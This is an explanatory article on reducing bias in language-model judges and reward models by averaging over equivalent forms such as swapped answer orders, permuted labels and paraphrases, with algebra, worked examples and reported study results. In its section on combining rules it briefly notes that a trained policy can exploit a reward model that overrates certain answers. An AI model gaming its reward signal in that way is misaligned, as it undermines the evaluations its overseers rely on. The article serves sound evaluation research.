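# Symmetrization as a defense against bias in judges: order swaps, paraphrases, label permutation and length correction

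## What judge artifacts are and how symmetrization answers them

Symmetrization reduces bias in judgments. An evaluator shows a judge several versions of a case that should all receive the same judgment, then combines the outputs so that reactions to irrelevant features tend to cancel. Psychologists used this method long before language models existed, but language models now provide the clearest examples. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, an open model. GPT-4 preferred the GPT-3.5 answer when it came first, but preferred Vicuna's when the researchers swapped the order.

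GPT-4's written reasons changed along with its verdict when the answers were swapped. In one order, its explanation described the GPT-3.5 answer as more detailed and cited that answer's points on dress code and language. In the other, it described Vicuna's answer as more detailed and cited forms of address and eye contact. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to doubt it. Telling the judge to ignore the order does not fix the problem. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) included this instruction in its prompt, and GPT-4 still gave conflicting results on 37 of 80 questions when answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT were swapped. Newer models still show the effect. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly favored whichever answer came second.

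A judge, in what follows, is any person or model that turns an answer, or a pair of answers, into a score or a preference. An artifact is a systematic effect on the judge's output of something that does not bear on the quality in question. The artifact in the etiquette case is position bias, a preference for an answer because of the place where it stands. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give the idea a precise form for scores. Let x be the input, s(x) the judge's score, and T a change that keeps the factual content and logic of the answer intact. An unbiased judge then satisfies

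E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where E denotes the average, and any significant departure counts as bias. Some of the changes they tested are crude: a prefix that credits the answer to GPT-4 or to the much older GPT-2, a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful, a statement that someone has carefully revised it.

Inputs that differ only by such a change are equivalent forms, meaning that they should receive the same judgment. The two orders of the etiquette pair are a clear example. Equivalence is a claim about the task that the evaluation's designer has to defend. Swapping two answers doesn't change the quality of either, but it is less obvious that an answer remains the same when a few explanatory phrases are added.

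### Who judges, and who relies on the judgment

A language model that grades text may score a single answer, commonly from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of systems, while single scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A reward model, unlike a prompted judge, has learned from preference data to give an answer a numerical score for use as a training signal. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, reward models score each answer independently and the higher score counts as the preference, so there is no order to swap, although length, style and wording can still affect the score. Developers use all these judgments to rank systems, and increasingly to train them.

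The policy is the model being trained. A judge or reward model scores its answers, and training shifts it toward the kinds of answer that scored well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, does this by drawing several answers to one prompt, scoring each, and reinforcing those above the group's average. An artifact in the scores affects what the policy learns only if it raises some answers in the group more than others. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats position bias as a reward design problem, and describes schemes that reward a judge both for correct verdicts and for verdicts that stay consistent when the answers are reordered.

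Crowd workers do large numbers of small tasks, usually online, in which they label an item or choose between two. Researchers pool the judgments of several workers into training data or a reference standard. Chatbot Arena is an unpaid variant in which visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Later work relies heavily on such votes. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) takes Arena votes as ground truth when it measures how well model judges agree with people, so an artifact in the votes would become part of the standard used to evaluate those judges.

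A questionnaire respondent judges statements by rating how much they agree with each one, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Psychologists and survey researchers add up the ratings and use the total to measure an attitude or trait. The typical artifact is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *The Likert-Type Scale* describes the standard way to build such a questionnaire, in which some statements express a positive attitude and others a negative one. In its example, one statement calls capital punishment legalized murder, and another says it gives murderers what they deserve. A supporter of capital punishment should reject the first and accept the second. Agreeing with both suggests acquiescence more than a view on capital punishment.

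### The recipe

The same procedure serves all of these settings.

1. Name a change that should not matter to the judgment.
2. Apply it, and put each resulting form to the judge.
3. Undo the effect of the change on the output, where it has one.
4. Combine the outputs under a rule fixed in advance.

After swapping the answers, the researcher has to translate the judge's verdict back to the original order, a step that is easy to overlook. In the etiquette case, GPT-4 chose the answer in first place both times, which looks consistent but means it preferred a different answer each time. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, include this translation in their definition of a position flip, which occurs when exchanging the answers changes which one the judge prefers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which uses the name "symmetrized evaluation protocol",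 treats the verdict as a signed quantity, so a consistent judge's verdict must change sign when the answers are swapped. On a five-point questionnaire, the researcher undoes a reversed statement by subtracting the response from 6. A respondent who marks 4 on both capital punishment statements then gets a 4 and a 2, which average to the neutral midpoint.

The combining rule merges the outputs by taking their mean, majority or minimum, or by counting a verdict only if all forms agree. Wang and colleagues average each answer's score over both positions. Zheng and colleagues declare a win only when one answer wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. Suppose a judge gives 8 to whichever answer comes first and 7 to the other. Each answer averages 7.5, and both rules return a tie. Now suppose answer A beats B 9 to 6 when A comes first, and loses 7 to 8 when B comes first. The averages are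 8 for A and 7 for B, so the mean picks A, while the stricter rule still returns a tie. The choice between the two rules depends on whether the evaluator would rather miss some real differences or report some false ones.

Residual bias is the systematic error that remains in a judge's verdicts after symmetrization. Agreement across forms does not show that this bias is small. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the order swap, the four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested matched the benchmark's reference answer only 60 to 69% of the time.

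Four versions of symmetrization are the most common with language-model judges. In one of them, the paraphrase ensemble, the evaluator rewords the judge's instructions or the text being judged in several ways and combines the judge's outputs.

| Trick | What it varies | What it assumes stays constant | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Which answer the judge sees first | The quality of each answer | Credit the verdict to the answer, whatever its place |
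| Label permutation | The letters, numbers or names attached to options or rubric levels | The meaning of each option or level | Translate the chosen label back into its meaning |
| Paraphrase ensemble | The wording of the instructions or of the text | The question the judge has to answer and the content of the text | Nothing to undo |
| Length correction | The difference in length between answers, usually within a statistical model | The quality an answer would have at another length | Nothing to undo; the model estimates the verdict at equal length |

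Some of these assumptions are safer than others. An order swap rarely changes anything but the order, but a paraphrase may slightly change the question. A longer answer may be longer because it contains more, and a correction that treats all length as an artifact then also removes some of the credit for quality.

### Random and systematic error

Asking a judge the identical question several times and averaging the answers reduces only random error, which varies from one query to the next. If the errors are independent, averaging n repeats shrinks their typical size by a factor of √n, so a hundred repeats reduce it to a tenth. Systematic error remains because it has the same direction every time.

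Shaik and colleagues separate the two unusually cleanly. They ran their judges, all small open models, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so leaves almost no random variation. On 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Testing reliability by running everything twice would therefore have made the judges look perfectly reliable. The finding extends beyond these few models. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured stability under repetition separately from consistency under reordering, across 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, and concluded that position bias is not due to chance.

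A judge that samples its output also makes random errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the trials went against the majority verdict, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to reproduce the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between trials, so part of the instability may be position bias rather than noise. A vote that reproduces the judge's own long-run verdict is also stable but may still be wrong.

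Symmetrization also uses several queries, so a fair comparison holds the number of queries fixed. Wang and colleagues compared six sampled judgments in a single order with three in each order. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 60.9% of questions with the single order and 62.5% with both orders; for ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Both differences favor the swap, but with 80 questions they amount to between one and three questions, which is weak evidence that swapping is better.

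The stronger argument is theoretical. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) construct two hypothetical models that respond identically to a prompt as originally written but reach different decisions after averaging over all its equivalent rewritings. A procedure that samples only from the original prompt gets the same evidence from both models, however long it runs. If the two models are equally likely, it must miss the averaged decision at least half the time. The proof doesn't show that the averaged decision is correct; that depends on the residual bias.

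### Counterbalancing before language models

People also show a form of position bias. Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, noticed that when people compare two equal stimuli one after the other, they tend to judge one of them as greater. As Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020) recount in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, Fechner named this the time-order error, and psychologists still disagree about how much of it comes from perception and how much from the response. Fechner's own large experiment was already counterbalanced, according to *The Creation of Scientific Psychology* (2021). Counterbalancing means designing a study so that every item appears equally often in every position or condition. With two conditions, half the participants take A then B, and the other half take B then A, which *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* describes as the simplest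 Latin square.

A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. Richardson (2018), in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, traces its experimental use to the French agronomist Cretté de Palluel, who reported in 1788 on sheep of four breeds fed four diets. Each month for four months he slaughtered one sheep of each breed and one from each diet, so that differences between breeds or seasons would not be mistaken for effects of the food. The statistician Ronald Fisher made the design standard from 1925, using it for field plots. In his example of 25 plots of beet, differences between rows and between columns of the field accounted for 70% of the variation in yield, and removing them cut the error variance by more than half. In 1943 Garrett and Zubin discussed the design for psychology, where experimenters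 wanted to balance the order in which participants met the conditions. Statistical models of paired comparison also came to include order effects, in work that *DIAL* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Balanced questionnaires apply the same logic to the direction of a statement instead of its position.

The main warning also comes from this older literature. The psychologist Grant pointed out in 1948 that the two-condition design cannot separate the effect of the treatment from an interaction, and Richardson stresses that giving half the participants the reverse order does not control for interactions between treatment and order. In judging, if first place helps one answer more than it helps the other, the average over both orders still favors the answer that gains more. Human participants also carry practice or a strategy over from one condition to the next. A language model that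 receives the two orders in separate conversations avoids this carryover, but the problem Grant identified remains.

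## What averaging over equivalent forms removes, and at what cost

A little algebra separates the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves behind. Take one case with several equivalent forms, such as the two orders of a pair, and let s(g) be the judge's score on form g after the researcher has translated it back. Let q be the true quality, which is the same in every form. The judge's error on a form is s(g) − q. Call the average of this error over all the forms b, and call whatever is left over on a particular form v(g). Then

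s(g) = q + b + v(g),

and v(g) averages to zero across the forms by construction. The mean score over all the forms is q + b. Averaging has deleted v, the form-dependent error, and left b, the shared error, at its full size.

On a randomly chosen form, the mean squared error is b² plus the mean square of v, because the cross term 2b·v(g) also averages to zero. Averaging over the forms reduces the error to b², a drop of exactly the mean square of v, provided that true quality is constant across the forms.

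Grant's interaction between treatment and order contributes to the shared error. Suppose that appearing first adds 0.8 to answer A's score but only 0.2 to answer B's. The judge's margin for A is then 0.8 too high when A comes first and 0.2 too low when B comes first. The shared error is the average of these, 0.3, and the form-dependent error is 0.5 in either direction. Averaging over both orders removes only the form-dependent error, so the margin for A is still 0.3 too high.

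### A worked example

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 point, but the judge adds 0.5 points to whichever answer appears first and 2 points to B for its irrelevant citations.

| | True difference | Effect of first place | Effect of citations | Judge's margin for A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | +1 | +0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 2.25 |
| B first | +1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 6.25 |
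| Mean of both orders | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 4 |

The judge prefers B in both orders, so an evaluator who counts only verdicts that stay the same after the swap would accept this wrong verdict. Averaging lowers the mean squared error from 4.25 to 4, and the difference of 0.25 is the square of the first-place effect, as the algebra requires. An evaluator who showed A first would have done better without averaging, because the error in that order was 1.5 and is now 2. The guarantee covers the average over both orders, so the error in one order may still increase.

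The averaged verdict is right only when the shared error is too small to reverse the true difference, so here the citations must be worth less than 1. If they were worth 0.8, the margins would be 0.7 and −0.3. The two orders would disagree, but their mean of 0.2 would give the correct verdict. Averaging cannot raise squared error, but it can lower the share of correct verdicts. If the citations were worth 1.2, the margins would be 0.3 and −0.7. A single random order would then give the correct verdict half the time, while the mean of −0.2 would always give the wrong one.

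None of this can be detected from the scores alone. A judge would produce the same margins of −0.5 and −1.5 if B really were better by 1 and the citations had no effect. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the general result for panels of judges, which is that adding any quantity to true quality and subtracting it from the error that all judges share leaves every score unchanged. Separating true quality from shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel or a further assumption.

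### Averaging as a projection

In the same example, the judge can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its margins in the two orders, (−0.5, −1.5). Judges that are insensitive to order lie on the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal, and so does the truth, at (1, 1). Averaging moves the judge to (−1, −1), the nearest point on the diagonal. This is an orthogonal projection, so repeating it changes nothing further. The judge's old position, its new position and the truth form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distances satisfy 8.5 = 0.5 + 8. Dividing by two, the number of forms, gives 4.25 = 0.25 + 4.

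In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove that the same result holds for more than two forms, including infinite families such as all the rotations of an image. Any predictor is the sum of two orthogonal parts, one symmetric and one that averages to zero over the forms. Averaging keeps only the symmetric part, which is the closest symmetric predictor to the original. If the target is also symmetric, mean squared error falls by the squared size of the part removed. The proof requires every form to be equally common in the data. A benchmark that always shows A first breaks this condition, and averaging can then increase the error, as it does from 2.25 to 4 in the example.

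Chen, Dobriban and Lee, in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019), describe the average over forms as the expected score given the case but not the form. They connect it to the Rao-Blackwell theorem, which justifies replacing an estimate with its average given the information that matters. The total variance of the scores is the sum of the variance between cases and the variance between forms of the same case, and averaging removes the second part. It doesn't change the overall mean score, so a judge that overrates one system by 0.3 points on average across a balanced benchmark will still overrate it by 0.3 after symmetrization.

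### Why repeating one form is not enough

Repeating a query in one form estimates q + b + v(g) more and more precisely, but it cannot show how much of the total is v(g). The two hypothetical models in Tahmasebi and Weber's proof could be judges comparing answers A and B. Both judges declare a tie whenever A comes first. When B comes first, one always prefers A and the other always prefers B. Averaged over the two orders, the first judge leans toward A and the second toward B.

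An evaluator who always shows A first sees only ties from either judge, so any procedure names A equally often with both. The chances of naming A and of naming B add up to at most 1, which is why the error rate is at least one half.

### How many forms are enough

An order swap has two forms, and a researcher can simply run both. Other changes produce far too many. Ten answers in a list have 10! or about 3.6 million orders, and a network of 20 points has 20! or about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible numberings. The researcher then has to average over a random sample of forms. If |G| is the number of forms and |S| the number drawn at random, Tahmasebi and Weber show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

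relative error ≤ (8/3) · √( log(|G|/δ) / |S| ).

The relative error is the typical distance between the sampled average and the full average, divided by the typical size of the form-dependent error before averaging. A value of 0 means the sample has removed all of that error, and 1 means it has removed none.

With δ at 0.05, the formula shows that 515 random orders are enough to halve the form-dependent error for the ten answers, and 1,290 random numberings are enough for the network. The network has about 670 billion times as many forms but needs only two and a half times as many queries. The formula is useless for small families. For four options it gives 176 samples, but there are only 24 orders, and running them all gives the exact average.

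For one fixed judge and one fixed case, the average over |S| independent random forms typically differs from the full average by v/√|S|, by ordinary Monte Carlo reasoning. This error does not depend on |G|, so the logarithm is unnecessary here. Similarly, an opinion poll's precision depends on its sample size and hardly at all on the country's population. Using four random forms instead of one halves the typical form-dependent error.

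With the logarithm, the guarantee covers all models at once. The researcher draws a single set of forms, and with the stated probability it works for every judge, every case and every way of extracting a verdict from the judge's output, including judges that nobody has built yet. A small fixed set can't work for every judge, because some judge will have an error that averaging over the set doesn't reduce at all. Suppose there are three statements, each of which can say either "taller than" or "shorter than", and the set contains only two changes: rewording the first and second statements, and rewording the second and third. Suppose also that a judge errs by +1 when an even number of statements say "shorter than" and by −1 when the number is odd. Neither change affects whether the number is even or odd, so averaging over them leaves the error the same. With n statements there are 2ⁿ forms,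 and Tahmasebi and Weber show that for any set of fewer than n changes, some error of this kind remains in full.

Removing the form-dependent error completely, for every model in a broad class, takes far more queries. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) had already shown that, under standard conditions, the number of queries must grow in proportion to |G|.

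### What new forms gained in experiments

Tahmasebi and Weber tested the theory on small open models that answered questions about networks, heights and school science. The models weren't grading anything, so the results show how averaging behaves but are only indirect evidence about judges. The researchers rewrote networks by renumbering the points and reordering the list of links, and height puzzles by reordering the statements and switching between "taller" and "shorter". Each comparison gave both methods 16 queries.

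| Task | Model | One answer | Vote over 16 answers to one form | Vote over 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count links, 24 points | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 81% | 92% |
| Count links, 16 points | Phi-4-mini | 71% | 89% | 99% |
| Count one point's links, 16 points | Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 85% | 94% |
| Find the tallest of 11 people | Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 79% | 99% |
| Count one point's links, 24 points | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 40% | 38% |
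| Is there a closed loop? 8 points | Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 69% | 65% |

Even with 64 queries on the 24-point counting task, repeated answers to one form levelled off at 89%, while answers to new forms reached 99.5%. A few forms brought most of the benefit, since four forms with four answers each scored 91% on that task and sixteen forms scored 93% in the same comparison.

With only sixteen rewritings, the right-hand side of the theoretical bound exceeds 1 for any family of ten or more forms, so the bound is uninformative. The models did much better than the worst case. In a separate test on networks of up to 32 points, the relative error stayed within about 10% of the Monte Carlo rate, 1/√|S|, and did not grow with network size.

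Across 98 combinations of model, network task and size, using new forms was significantly better than repeating the same form in 24 and significantly worse in 3. As theory predicts, most of the gains (20 of 24) came from the 60 combinations where the model's answer changed with the form in more than half of the cases and a single answer was right more than 40% of the time. The average improvement was 2.1 points in those 60 combinations and zero in the other 38.

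All three losses came from the closed-loop question. On networks without a loop, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" 48% of the time on the starting form and 62% of the time across all the forms. Where wrong answers are in the majority, a vote makes them more certain, whether it runs over repeats or over new forms. Tahmasebi and Weber's bound on the error rate has a separate term for this. The error rate with sampled forms is at most

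R_G + P(Δ ≤ t) + a remainder proportional to log(|G|/δ) / (t²|S|),

where R_G is the error rate of the full average over all forms and Δ is the lead of the top answer over the runner-up in that average. The threshold t can take any positive value, and sets what counts as a near tie. More forms shrink the remainder, but R_G stays where it is.

In their multiple-choice test of 500 science questions with four options each, voting over 16 orderings of the options raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 91.8% to 94.6%. Counting the votes by raw letter, without mapping each letter back to its option, gave an accuracy of 24.4%, which is about chance.

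The gains are smaller outside such tidy tasks. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) compared paraphrases with repeated sampling on six benchmarks, mainly with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Paraphrasing gained 1.8 percentage points over a single query and beat repeated sampling on five of the six benchmarks. Kozodoi and colleagues doubt that a gain of one or two points always justifies two to six times the cost.

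Running every form at every query is sometimes unnecessary. A developer who controls training can do the extra computation once, by training the model on randomly rewritten examples. When Tahmasebi and Weber did this with a tiny model, its answers stopped depending on the form, and averaging added nothing. An evaluator who needs only a benchmark average can spread the forms over the cases instead of running every form on every case. *CyclicJudge* (2026) does the same with judges that differ in strictness, rotating them across the cases so that each case needs only one judgment and the differences in strictness cancel in the total. At equal budget, this gave the most stable scores of the allocation schemes it compared.

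### What each combining rule rewards

The projection argument is about the mean. Other rules treat the form-dependent error differently, and suit different purposes.

| Rule | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A high total over the forms | How uneven the scores are |
| Majority or median | Doing well in most forms | How bad the remaining forms are |
| Minimum | Having no weak form | Every form except the worst |
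| Agreement only | The same verdict in every form | The size of the lead, and every case with a split verdict |

None of these rules removes the shared error. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the mean, the median and the minimum, so each rule returns q + b plus a term that depends only on v. That term is zero for the mean. For the minimum, it is the most negative value of v, which tends to get lower as the number of forms grows, so a minimum over sixteen forms is not comparable with a minimum over two. In the worked example, the mean is −1 and the minimum is −1.5, and B wins under every rule in the table.

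Much of the experience with these rules comes from ensembles of reward models, where several models score the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that taking the mean does not stop a policy from exploiting a single member that overrates an answer, because that member still raises the mean. Taking the minimum does stop this, but it also gives a good answer a low score if just one member underrates it. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), argue for rules that return a lower score when members disagree, and tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. When applied to equivalent forms, such a penalty depends entirely on v, so it lowers the scores of answers that are rated differently across forms but does not correct an undeserved bonus that is the same in every form.

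A majority or a median protects against one stray result. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges for this reason. When two judges give 1 and one gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. The majority and the mean can also favor different answers. If three forms give margins of 3, −0.5 and −0.5, where positive margins favor A, the majority favors B and the mean favors A. The mean is better if the size of a margin is informative, and the majority is better if the judge's large margins are mostly noise.

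With more than two forms or judges, agreement is a matter of degree. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes thresholds from a simple majority up to unanimity, with a draw whenever the votes fall short. A higher threshold makes the verdicts more certain but produces fewer of them. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), scores that more than half of the wordings agreed on correlated with human scores at 0.63 on one dataset, against 0.54 for the plain average, but the higher figure leaves out the cases without such agreement. Agreement can also come from shared error, because two orders agree whenever q + b is larger in size than the order effect, and either a large true difference q or a large shared error b can make it so.

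The same arithmetic applies when different judges take the place of different forms. If J judges have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as about 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 2. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested predictions of majority-vote accuracy on two benchmarks. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation were off by less than 1. Mixing model families was not enough to make the errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. Unlike an order swap, a panel can still remove an error that one judge makes in every equivalent form and the others do not make. Errors common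 to all the judges remain, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that when reward models share a bias, enlarging the ensemble leads training toward the policy that their biased average favors.

### Where the forms are not exactly equivalent

The theorems about sampling assume that the changes form a group, meaning that applying two changes in a row is equivalent to a single change in the family, and that every change can be undone by another in the family. Order swaps and permutations meet these conditions, but paraphrases do not, because a paraphrase of a paraphrase can drift away from the original, no operation reliably restores the first wording, and nobody can list all the wordings. Adding or cutting text to change its length has the same problem. Averaging over a fixed list of paraphrases still removes the variation within that list, but a different list may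 give a different answer, and the guarantee for all models at once no longer holds.

Tahmasebi and Weber measured how often paraphrasing changes the meaning by asking Phi-4-mini to reword descriptions of networks. About 12% of the rewordings no longer described the same network when it had 12 points, and about 33% when it had 24. After they discarded the faulty rewordings, averaging still beat repetition by 9.8 percentage points on counting links in 12-point networks. For 24-point networks, averaging over paraphrases reached 87%, compared with 100% for exact rewritings of the same networks. When Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased its own questions, many rewordings were near duplicates, and the gain on link counting was only 0.7 percentage points. Useful forms have to differ enough to change the judge's errors while keeping the same meaning. Kozodoi and colleagues similarly found that deliberate misspellings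 made a model's answers disagree on more questions than paraphrases did (37.8% compared with 27.4%) but improved accuracy less.

The more serious failure is a false equivalence, where true quality changes from form to form. Let u(g) be the deviation of true quality from its average over forms. A judge that sees one form has a mean squared error of b² plus the mean square of v. Averaging over forms removes both u and v, which leaves a mean squared error of b² plus the mean square of u. Averaging therefore helps only if the judge's form-dependent errors are larger, in mean square, than the real differences that averaging removes. Suppose an explanation makes answer A better by 1 point, and A without the explanation is exactly as good as B. A perfect judge gives margins of 1 and 0. An evaluator who treats the explanation as extra length and averages the two margins gets 0.5, which is wrong for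 both versions.

This limit applies to any method that gives all the forms the same score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove that the squared error of any such predictor is at least the variance of the true value across the forms. They illustrate the corresponding result for classification with printed digits, using a network whose output cannot change when the image is rotated or flipped. On the digit 0, which looks the same upside down, it was as accurate as an ordinary network, at 99.7%. On the digit 6, which becomes a 9, its accuracy was 63%, against 95% for the ordinary network. The theory predicted 50% for 6 and 9. The network probably did a little better because in some fonts an inverted 9 is not quite a 6.

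Tahmasebi and Weber could filter out their bad paraphrases because a network has an exact list of links, which a second query can extract from each paraphrase and compare with the original. No such list exists for the quality of an essay or a chatbot's reply, so checking that a reworded answer is as good as the original requires a judgment of quality, which the judge was supposed to provide.

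## Swapping the order of the answers

Unlike a paraphrase, an order swap can't change the quality of an answer. How much a swap helps depends on how strongly the judge prefers one position, relative to the difference in quality between the two answers.

### A model of the slot effect

Let d be the quality gap between answers A and B as the judge perceives it, positive when A seems better. Let b be the slot effect, positive when the judge favors whichever answer comes first. A simple model of the judge is then

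P(A wins | A first) = σ(d + b)

P(A wins | A second) = σ(d − b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The reverse operation turns a probability p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Moving A from first place to second lowers the log-odds by 2b and leaves d alone.

If d = 0.5 and b = 2, A wins with probability 0.924 in first place and 0.182 in second, for a mean of 0.553. A judge with no slot effect would choose A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622, so the mean favors the right answer but understates its lead. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5, which converts back to exactly 0.622. *DIAL* proves that averaging the log-odds recovers the unbiased probability for every pair under the model. The mean probability always favors the same answer as the unbiased probability, but it is closer to one half whenever d and b are both nonzero.

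In the table, b stays at 2 and the gap varies. The last column gives the chance that two sampled verdicts, one in each order, have different winners.

| Quality gap d | P(A wins), A first | P(A wins), A second | Mean probability | Mean log-odds, converted back | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.182 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 0.881 | 50% |
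| 4 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 12% |

Averaging log-odds requires the judge's probabilities. Some providers expose them; otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate them by sampling. If ten samples in one order all choose the same answer, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so the plain mean of the probabilities is safer.

Most judges return a letter and no probability. Suppose a judge always picks the answer with the higher total. It chooses A when d + b is positive if A comes first, and when d − b is positive if A comes second. Its two verdicts agree only if |d| is larger than |b|, and Zheng and colleagues' rule turns every other pair into a tie. With b = 2, gaps of d = 0.1 and d = 1.9 both become ties, although a judge without a slot effect would choose the better answer 52% and 87% of the time, respectively. The swap removes the preference for first place, but the verdicts no longer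 distinguish between close pairs, and two strong models will produce many of these.

A judge that samples its verdicts loses data in the same way, but the slot effect doesn't bias the verdicts that remain. The odds that A wins in both orders rather than B are e^(d+b) · e^(d−b) = e^(2d), so b cancels. In the example, A wins both orders 17% of the time and B 6%, while the remaining 77% of pairs split. Among the split pairs, the odds that the judge chose first place twice rather than second place twice are e^(2b), whatever the quality gap, so an evaluator can estimate the size of the slot effect from these pairs alone.

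### How often judges change their verdict

Shi and colleagues measured 15 judges in three ways. Repetition stability is the share of identical repeats that return the most common verdict. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge reaches the same result in both orders. Preference fairness runs from −1, if every pair flips toward whichever answer comes first, to +1, if every pair flips toward whichever comes second. The published formula simplifies to the number of flips toward second place minus the number toward first, divided by the number of pairs.

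Each judge compared 30 models' answers to the 80 chat questions of MT-Bench with the answers of Vicuna-13B, and 10 models' work on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, with a human's. Both orders together came to 4,800 verdicts per judge on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench. A selection of the results:

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
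|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

Claude 3 Haiku flipped on 77% of the DevBench pairs, nearly always toward the second answer, as would happen with a large negative b. GPT-4's results on MT-Bench don't fit a single b. It nearly always repeated its verdict when given an identical prompt, so a common slot effect would send almost all its flips one way. But its flips, on 18% of pairs, were split almost evenly between the two directions. The effect must therefore change sign between tasks or pairs. GPT-4 also leaned slightly toward the second answer on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench.

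As the logistic model predicts, position consistency rose steeply with the quality gap, which Shi and colleagues measured as the distance between a model's win rate and one half. Part of this relationship is built into the measure, because they counted every flipped pair as half a win. A model whose pairs all flipped would have a win rate of exactly one half and a measured gap of zero, however good its answers were. This scoring also means that position consistency can never fall below twice the measured gap. The length of the question, the answers and the whole prompt had very little influence on position bias. In fewer than 2% of the cases, eight or more of the 15 judges disagreed with the most common choice. The hardest cases typically combined such disagreement with closely matched win rates and position bias in most of the judges.

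Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied newer models on a larger scale in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, all at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. They measured position bias on pairs judged in both orders, as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that went to the answer shown first. On MT-Bench, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

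They also ran 16 of the judges three to five times on the same items to measure test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest reliability, 0.992, and the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox, but the logistic model predicts it. A large slot effect b pushes the probability in each order toward 0 or 1, which makes a judge more repeatable.

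The smaller differences in Norman and colleagues' bias figures are less reliable. If a judge never declares ties, its flip rate must be at least twice its position bias, because a pair with a stable winner adds one verdict for the first position and one for the second. Llama 3.3 70B has a bias of 0.057, which would require flips on at least 11% of pairs, but its reported flip rate on the same benchmark is 7.7%. Ties are probably counted differently in the two measures. Norman and colleagues also switched off reasoning in seven models that normally reason before answering, so the results don't show how those models judge when they reason first.

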